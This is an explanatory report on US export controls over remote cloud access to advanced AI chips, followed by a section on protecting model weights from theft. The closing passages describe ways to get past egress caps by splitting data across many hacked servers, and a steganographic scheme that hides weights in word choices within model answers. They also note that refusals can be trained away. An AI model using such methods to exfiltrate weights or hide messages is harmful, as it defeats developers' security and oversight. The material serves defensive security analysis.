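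BIS had asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. Providers said they had no standard set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters worried about cost. Some thought skilled hackers would get past any identity check, and others thought foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. BIS offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse.

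The proposal would have done little about rentals in Malaysia. It applied to American providers and their resellers, so a Singapore company that owned Nvidia chips, as Megaspeed did, would have had no duty to check its customers. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

BIS's next attempt used export law. On 13 May 2025, the administration having decided not to enforce a broader Biden-era rule on AI exports, BIS issued a *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It described the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions and listed three activities that might need a licence:

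- exporting chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country
- transferring chips that a provider already has, if the new user will train models for such companies
- supporting such training in any way as a US person

All three depended on knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. A Malaysian provider could keep serving a customer in Shanghai who was building a shopping assistant. The provider needed a licence if it knew the customer was building something for a Chinese intelligence agency, but it was unlikely to be told this when the account was opened. BIS warned companies against deliberately avoiding such knowledge. It also said it might put foreign companies that helped with this kind of training on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if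 they had broken no rule.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the May 2025 documents were not regulations but did raise the standard of care BIS expected. The threat of blacklisting probably mattered most to foreign providers, since they needed to keep buying American chips. But the statement covered only training, so it did not apply to customers who rented chips to run a finished model.

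In January 2026 BIS put conditions on remote use into a rule about selling chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, and replaced it with a case-by-case review. One limit was a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

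1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

This is under the limit. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast and exceeds it.

An exporter who wanted the case-by-case review had to describe to BIS how the Chinese buyer would check its own customers. The checks had to keep out military and intelligence users and companies on the Entity List. Other Chinese companies could use the chips remotely, but the exporter had to list every intended IaaS user from China and seven other places. If the buyer rented out the chips, it also had to agree not to give any undisclosed party the weights of models trained on them without BIS's permission.

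BIS could do this without calling remote use an export, because the sale itself needed a licence and remote use was one of the things the seller had to account for, much as it had been under the APP exception. The weakness was that BIS would learn about remote users in China from the exporter, who would learn about them from the buyer. BIS promised to check the information routinely, but it had few officers abroad. The conditions also did not cover clusters outside China, so a Malaysian data centre generally did not have to screen its remote users, even if it had faster chips than the H200s in a Chinese data centre that did.

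### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress wanted to change the statute itself. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before the China sales rule took effect.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, adds remote access to the activities the government may control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It leaves BIS's reading of "export" unchanged. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk"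 to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would let BIS require licences for rentals, but it doesn't ban any itself. BIS would first have to write regulations saying which items, customers and uses need a licence, and it could write narrow ones or none at all.

Senators McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, S. 3519, in December 2025. It is narrower in almost every respect.

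| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Any item under US jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which BIS defines by technical specifications |
| By what means | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Finding of risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
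| Duration | No end date | 10 years |

Members of the House may not all have had the same bill in mind. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told colleagues that remote access meant access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate text has that limit, but the House text doesn't.

The Senate bill's examples of serious risks include surveillance designed to undermine human rights, and training a model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automatically finds and exploits software flaws, or evades human control through deception. BIS might find these hard to use as tests for a licence, because a developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training it.

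IAPS thinks the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. The bill uses the US government's standard definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so it would not cover a company that trained the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms as a service to the bill, including any managed service for training or running AI models. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could perhaps escape the rule by adding some of its own software on top of the machines.

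The House text has the opposite problem, because it appears to cover finished applications too. BIS could then require licences for foreigners to use American AI models, and the current law on this is unclear. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS points out that it isn't clear whether the order applied to people who only used the models over a network. Anthropic shut off access, presumably because it thought the order did apply to them. Under BIS's 2014 reasoning, using the models this way would not have been an export of software. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to limit this power, so that the government relies less on rules meant for other purposes.

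### Arguments over the bill

Supporters mostly argue that renting a chip is as good as buying one. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wants cloud access to follow the same rules as physical shipments and providers to check their customers. The comparison is convincing for training, since a company that rents chips for three months gets the same model as one that owns them, but it ignores a provider's ability to cut off a customer.

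Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on the 2009 opinion. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) warns that the House bill could disrupt systems that have treated computing power as outside export law for nearly twenty years. Latham & Watkins advise customers to plan for losing their cloud services while a licence application is pending. The bill also covers negligent access, so someone could break the rules unintentionally, though criminal cases would still require the same proof of intent.

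These are good reasons to prefer narrow regulations. They are weaker if BIS uses the power only for large clusters of advanced chips, because few customers rent such clusters and providers already know a fair amount about those customers.

The worry about losing customers to foreign competitors was a stronger argument against the 2024 proposal than it is against the Remote Access Security Act. The 2024 proposal covered American providers, so a customer could avoid it by going to a Malaysian one. The Act's controls would depend on the chip, so a Malaysian provider using Nvidia hardware would be under the same rules, and the customer would have to find a provider with Chinese chips. The rules would still be harder to enforce against a provider in Malaysia than against one in Virginia.

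Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer of working for a foreign adversary. Existing law restricts what providers may disclose to the government about customers' content and records, so they may be afraid to report such suspicions.

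Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify who their users are, but the sponsors' description mentions only voluntary reports. These would be useful if a provider noticed something odd and wanted to help, but a provider that didn't want to lose a large customer could keep quiet.

At the end of July 2026, the Remote Access Security Act was waiting for a vote in the Senate. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, alone or as part of the annual defence bill. When BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November, it kept to the existing legal categories. The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence for the export, reexport or transfer of the chips themselves if a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

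## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. It is an interim final rule, which means BIS put it into force before taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export control statute to skip the usual advance notice, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

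The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other departments for comment. This time, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, had resisted until the White House forced it to publish.

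### Who needs a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a person needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The threshold for computing power is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The requirement depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered rather than where the data centre is. Some news reports confused the two. Johnson, for example, describes the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

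AIAIAI.FYI summarises the rule as treating remote access as an export. The effect is similar, but BIS still regulates the chip, when it is sold, resold or put to a different use. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 1,000 Nvidia B200s to a data centre in Norway. Section 744.24 does not apply if Norwegian oil companies will use them, but if the server maker knows that a company in Shanghai has rented them all, it needs a licence for the same shipment.

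BIS has long used end-use controls like this for weapons programmes, where an ordinary pump may need a licence because of what the buyer plans to do with it. This approach let BIS act without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, and it also covers foreign data centres that use Nvidia chips. But a licence is required only when somebody ships a chip or changes its use, which makes the rule harder to apply to chips already in place.

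According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. The EAR often exempt foreign-made products with little American content. BIS removed that exemption here, so a company can't avoid the rule by building a covered chip into a foreign server.

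The seller must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker whose buyer has signed only one tenant, Alibaba, has knowledge. A server maker that declines to look at the tenant list because it can guess what is on it probably does too. One that asks sensible questions, gets convincing lies and sees nothing odd probably does not. The responsibility then falls mainly on the data centre, which knew the truth.

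The headquarters test comes from the existing controls on selling chips, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of them.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site or suggests products in an online shop, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is probably very valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on such systems. But it makes compliance harder to check. A data centre operator can count the chips a tenant rents without inspecting the tenant's work, but has to inspect it to tell whether the tenant is using them to recommend videos or train a language model. Some systems are also hard to classify, such as a shopping assistant that both chats with customers and recommends products.

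BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve some large rentals and attach conditions, as it did in January for chips sold into China. It could, for example, require a data centre to report what a tenant uses, which would add a service control to the chip licence.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800. Dividing the threshold by this gives the number of H100s that a customer can use before anyone needs a licence:

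12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which draw about a megawatt before cooling. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 39,500, so the limit is about 300 B200s, or slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks.

Training usually involves 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at about half its 8-bit speed, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform this many operations in a day:

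760 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>

At that rate, a training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about four months. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly that many operations to train its V3 model in 2024. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years.

| Cluster, at 40% utilisation | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
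|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 1 | 4 months | over 10 years |
| Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 7.6 | 15 days | 16 months |
| 20,000 H100s | 26 | 4 days | 5 months |

So the threshold is low enough to catch any rental that could train a leading model in a reasonable time. A small lab could still rent enough computing power below the threshold to train a model that was impressive two years ago, adapt an open-weight model, or run finished models for a fair number of customers. BIS says it wants to control computing power at a level suitable for either "training or running" advanced models, so the rule is broader in this respect than the agency's 2025 policy statement, which covered only training.

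TPP measures how fast chips are, and the threshold does not depend on how long the customer keeps them. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year can perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations without a licence, while one that rents 7,600 for ten days needs a licence even though it performs less than a third as many. A limit on total operations would track the size of a training run better, but someone would have to meter the operations each customer performs. To check a limit on capacity, an auditor needs only the rental contract and a count of the chips.

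It is less clear how the limit applies to a data centre with several Chinese tenants. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s in the same building, they are under the limit when counted separately but over it when counted together, so a cautious operator would count them together.

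### Chips that are already in place

Data centres often change customers. If BIS looked only at the first sale, a Malaysian company could buy chips for local banks in March and rent them to a Shanghai lab in April. BIS therefore requires a licence for such a change as well. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must apply for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

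BIS can require a licence when chips stay in the same data centre but their users change, for example from banks to a Shanghai lab, because a change of end user counts as an in-country transfer. A Malaysian data-centre owner may therefore need permission from BIS, a US agency, before renting its chips to a Chinese customer, even if it bought them years ago from a third company.

If a data centre was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS gave it 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual in that BIS doesn't say they will have broken the law, perhaps because it is hard to identify an export or transfer that took place after the rule came into force. The threat may work anyway, since a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon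 have trouble keeping its customers.

Before the rule came out, one major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to secure capacity abroad, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Signing early would have given such a company three months at most, because the deadline applies to existing customers too. Chip shipments already in transit on 19 November got less time and have to be completed by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

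### The five countries

The second main part of the rule concerns where chips are sent rather than who uses them. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

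This part makes up for a weakness in section 744.24, which depends on what the seller knows. If a server maker sells 5,000 chips to a data centre in Johor and does not know who the tenants will be, section 744.24 does not require it to apply for a licence. The country rule does, so BIS can ask about the tenants before the chips leave. In Japan, where Tencent has used Blackwell chips through a local company, BIS still has to rely on the seller or the data centre to come forward.

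Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need the country licence as long as the shipments appear in reports, which Stan says are due monthly. So Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. But the exemption covers only the country licence. If Oracle rents a large cluster in Johor to ByteDance, as it has done, section 744.24 applies to Oracle as it would to anyone else.

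BIS also tightened its rules for the factories that make and package advanced chips. It presumes that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, which some could do by relying on particular facts about the chip or its designer. The new rule leaves fewer ways to do this when the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to the licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese company that lost its rented Nvidia chips might design its own and have them made in Taiwan.

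### Some hard cases

A Chinese customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five data centres and stay under the threshold at each site, even though the total of 3,500 is more than four times the threshold. BIS adds sites together only if they are linked, which according to Morrison Foerster means that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five sites run by one company as a single cloud would count as linked, but five owned by unrelated companies apparently would not.

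How much the customer gains from this depends on whether it is training a model or running one. The chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, and a customer who connected the five sites well enough for that would arguably have linked them, though the owners might never find out. Running a finished model is much easier to split up. The customer could put a copy of the model's weights at each site and send every request to the least busy one. This would balance workloads across the sites, but the customer would be doing it, so it isn't obvious that BIS could treat the data centres as linked. Small, separate sites would suit Chinese labs well if they move their training to China and run their models abroad, as SemiAnalysis thinks they may, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

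Shell companies are a more familiar problem. The rule still applies to a company registered in Singapore if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It also applies when a Chinese company uses a middleman, because it covers indirect access and computing power provided "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one. These links can be hard to discover, so BIS requires data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country.

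That inquiry is wider than the headquarters test. A check would reveal a Singapore start-up's minority investor in Beijing, for example, but the start-up could still rent as much as it liked. A Chinese company that really moved its head office to Singapore and left no parent company in China would also seem to escape section 744.24. BIS would have to decide whether the move was real, which is much the same question it faces about Megaspeed.

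The third case is a data centre in the United States. The rule requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which means a transfer within a foreign country, even though BIS writes of data centres "wherever located". A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia therefore needs no licence, because the chips undergo none of the three. The same is true of data centres that Chinese companies build for themselves in the United States. American officials can visit these data centres or demand their records, but section 744.24 gives BIS no authority over this use, even though the Chinese company would get the same model as from a data centre in Johor.

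"Indirect access" could in principle include customers who rent no chips but still use someone else's computing power, such as a bank in Shanghai that sends questions to a language model hosted by a Singapore company. But few API customers would keep the equivalent of 760 H100s busy, and the provider spreads their requests over shared chips. BIS's older opinions on hosted software also suggest that such use isn't covered. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use without entirely overturning it. Ordinary API customers therefore seem safe. A Chinese company that reserved a whole cluster to run a hosted model for its own use would be taking a bigger risk, because this would differ from a rental only in name.

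The result changes if the Chinese company runs the model itself. When a Hangzhou company rents 2,000 H100s in Jakarta to run its chatbot for Indonesian users, the data centre needs a licence because it is supplying computing power to the Hangzhou company, even though no user is in China. If an Indonesian company downloads the same model and runs it for the same users, the Hangzhou company gets no computing power and section 744.24 doesn't apply.

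### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". A lot of money depends on them, because they bear on whether, for example, an operator that rented a data centre to Alibaba for two years was repeatedly breaking the law.

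Wiley thinks the earlier rentals were lawful. The firm relies on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions to conclude that, before this rule, US export controls did not prohibit data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence.

BIS could still argue that some of the arrangements broke the law. It has required licences for chips sent "for" companies headquartered in China, and a cluster bought, installed and reserved for a single Chinese tenant looks a lot like one "for" that company. If the data centre first used the chips for something else, BIS could point to the change of end user. If the training had a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, BIS could also cite its 2025 policy statement.

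These arguments may work in particular cases, but they are weak when applied to the whole business. If renting chips to Chinese companies had generally been illegal, BIS would not have needed a new control with its own threshold, and giving existing data centres 90 days to apply for a licence would have been strange. Companies that relied on the published opinions have a good defence, much better than that of companies that hid who their tenants were.

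### What sellers and data centres did next

Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers now refuse to supply data centres that will rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia's own limit, set earlier in November, had been about half of a provider's business.

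A Chinese start-up that wants 50 H100s for a month is well under the threshold, so nobody needs a licence under section 744.24 to serve it. But after the sale, a server maker can't easily check whether the start-up is now using 5,000. The maker risks penalties if it should have known about the increase, and one small tenant isn't worth much to it. Refusing all Chinese tenants is therefore cheaper than counting their TPP, and small customers may lose access that BIS chose to leave them.

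Shipments to Southeast Asia have largely stopped, at least for now. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and data centres that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of $12.58 billion in delays and cancellations presumably reflects this kind of business.

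Stan reports that owners are also offering thousands of Nvidia B300s for resale, including many that were meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian data centres are looking for American buyers, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month, which helps American AI companies that are short of chips. The fall is consistent with capacity moving from Chinese customers to others, but one month of prices isn't enough to tell how much of it the rule caused.

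China has threatened countermeasures, though the rule may also bring Huawei more customers.

### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. It also asks whether new licences will reduce smuggling more than better enforcement of the old rules would, and how anyone will measure success. These are fair questions. The choice of Malaysia and Singapore is easy to explain, given the trade figures and the Megaspeed case, but Brazil is harder because almost all the well-known cases of smuggling and rental are in Asia.

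More licences also mean more work for BIS, which has few officers abroad. It now has to review chip sales to five more countries, along with applications from data centres that have never dealt with it before. Customs officers and location checks also cannot reveal an unlicensed rental. The evidence is in tenancy contracts, payment records and network logs, most of which belong to foreign companies that would lose money by handing them over.

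BIS mainly relies on making the companies do the checking and punishing those that do it badly. It can put a data centre on the Entity List or temporarily bar it from receiving exports. It also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. The threat against a whole country gives Malaysia's government a reason to inspect data centres itself, which it can do far more easily than American officials. Carrying out the threat would hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong, so BIS would probably do it only in a flagrant case.

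The threat to cut off future chips is more credible, because BIS can aim it at one company and that company's suppliers have already shown that they are nervous. A cutoff would not affect models that a tenant has already trained, and BIS removed its export classification for model weights in the same rule.

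## Guarding model weights as files

Model weights are a file, so a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the weights to its own computers, and a thief can copy weights that a developer keeps private. Developers' security staff are mostly responsible for protecting weights, but the US government also briefly had an export control on them.

### What a thief gains

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's screening of requests and answers, and the developer can't cut off the person using it. The copy may still refuse to help with a weapon, because developers train models to refuse such requests, but whoever holds the weights can stop the refusals with a little more training.

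In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model". BIS was more concerned about the weights than about other parts of a model because the design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but they produce nonsense without trained weights, and training those takes thousands of chips several months.

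Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model but still needs some chips to run it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fits on two standard eight-chip servers. That is enough for a small group of users, but a company offering the stolen model to millions of people would need many more servers, and export controls on chips would make them harder to get.

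Weights are in some ways the easiest of a developer's secrets to guard, because they are a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with training methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and which an employee can sometimes reveal in a short conversation. But a rival who learns the methods still has to pay for a training run.

### Classification 4E091

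BIS published its framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created export classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS used training operations as a rough measure of ability. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

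Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and it thought that small companies and independent safety researchers gained more from such models than criminals did. People could also train an open-weight model further and export the result without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, since nobody would have a reason to steal one. The level at which closed models needed a licence would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open-weight model.

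Sending the weights of a model covered by the classification to any other country required a licence. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States or any of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, if they met certain security conditions. These companies could keep copies anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. An American developer could have put a copy in its own data centre in Brazil, but it would have needed a licence to give one to a Brazilian company, which BIS would normally have refused.

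The same Brazilian company could have used the model through an API, on which BIS placed no new restrictions. BIS presented this as an advantage of controlling the file, because people everywhere could benefit from the model while the weights, and the safeguards around them, stayed with the developer. This approach was also consistent with BIS's older opinions on hosted software.

Classification 4E091 would also have covered weights trained on rented chips, whether in the United States or abroad on chips subject to US rules. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model on such chips in Malaysia would have needed a licence to take the weights home, unless it published them first. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told American cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted to train a model of this size.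 Now that 4E091 is gone, a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, where section 744.24 doesn't apply, needs no licence under that classification to download the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The weights control was part of a package that limited how many chips most countries could buy, and it was dropped along with the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed 4E091 in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

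Removing it probably made little difference to theft, since a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves and developers of closed models already had commercial reasons not to hand over their weights. But the government lost a way to set security conditions for copies stored abroad. It can still require a licence for a particular model, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

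### Which attackers a developer tries to stop

Developers often describe their security in terms that come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. They also estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and proposed five security levels. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise what a system at each level can probably withstand:

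- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as a major state's intelligence service
- SL5: most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the top level, SL5, as protection against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The document is a draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy at Anthropic, among others, though this doesn't mean that they endorse the whole document.

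Anthropic's commitments are more modest. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). ASL-3 is the company's own standard, distinct from RAND's SL3, and combines limits on misuse with protection of the weights. That same month, the company decided that ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

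In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
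| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research on new security methods; central logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4; controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own, because a cautious developer that stopped to meet it might fall behind less cautious ones. That worry is reasonable, but foreign intelligence services are probably the attackers most interested in the weights of a model that can do AI research, and Anthropic has not promised the level of security it thinks is needed to stop them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2026 the company had started two "moonshot" projects, which the policy describes as a search for unconventional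 ways to stop the best-resourced attackers.

### Weights in storage and weights in use

A file in storage is fairly easy to protect. The developer can encrypt it, store the key elsewhere and give very few people access to either. For ASL-3, Anthropic planned to abolish standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire after a limited time. The company also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

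According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though developers are increasingly keeping them inside data centres.

A model that serves customers is harder to protect. The chips have to load the weights into memory and decrypt them before they can calculate anything. Each machine can answer a limited number of requests at once, so the developer needs many copies. If each copy of a 1 TB model takes 16 H100s, a service that runs on 20,000 of them has 1,250 copies in memory. Many of these may be in cloud companies' data centres, which have their own technicians, administrators and suppliers.

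Each of these machines also has to send data out all day to answer paying customers, so it needs an outgoing connection, which a machine that only stores the weights can do without.

### How much data leaves the building

The size of model weights gives them some protection, because a terabyte takes longer to move than a stolen email or a page of source code. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) starts from the premise that weights can leave a data centre only on a physical object, such as a hard drive, or through its internet connection. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes to exploit the weights' size by capping how much data can leave. Anthropic has adopted such caps, according to a LessWrong forum post by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic.

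Without a cap, a thief with a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send out 1 TB in 80 seconds. The difficulty is that a popular service sends out a lot of data anyway. Suppose it produces a trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and each takes up about four bytes:

size of the model: 10<sup>12</sup> parameters × 1 byte = 1 TB

daily traffic: 10<sup>12</sup> tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB

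Every six hours, the service sends out as much data as the whole model contains. To make stealing the model take at least 100 days, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at 10 GB a day. That is 1/400 of the normal traffic, so the service would have to turn away almost all of its customers.

A looser cap is still useful. With a limit of 4 TB a day, a thief would need at least six hours instead of 80 seconds, and finishing in six hours would block every customer's answers, which someone would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowed traffic would need two and a half days, which gives security staff some time to react.

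The developer could also spread the service over ten data centres and cap each at 0.4 TB a day. Stealing the model through one site would then take two and a half days, even if the thief used all of that site's traffic. But each site has a complete copy, so a thief who broke into all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in six hours. Rinberg and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 10,000 hacked servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

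The draft SL5 standard avoids the problem by not serving outside customers from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data that holds even if other defences fail. Transfers above that limit would have to leave on encrypted disks. The enclaves are part of a network with no outside connection, which developers would use for training and for their own research. Thiergart and colleagues think this may be acceptable for a company close to automating AI research, which might earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it. But training one model across several sites might become impractical, since the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data by disk.

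### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a server could smuggle out the weights using steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent. When "nice" and "good" would both sound natural in a model's answer, the hacked server could choose "nice" to send a 1 and "good" to send a 0. Over enough answers, an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the whole file from text that looks normal.

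Smuggling the weights out by hiding them in the service's responses to an accomplice would be slow and expensive. At one hidden bit per token, 1 TB of weights would take 8 trillion tokens, or eight days of the entire service's output. At $25 per million tokens, the accomplice would pay $200 million. A state might pay that for a leading model, but it would probably try to bribe an employee first.

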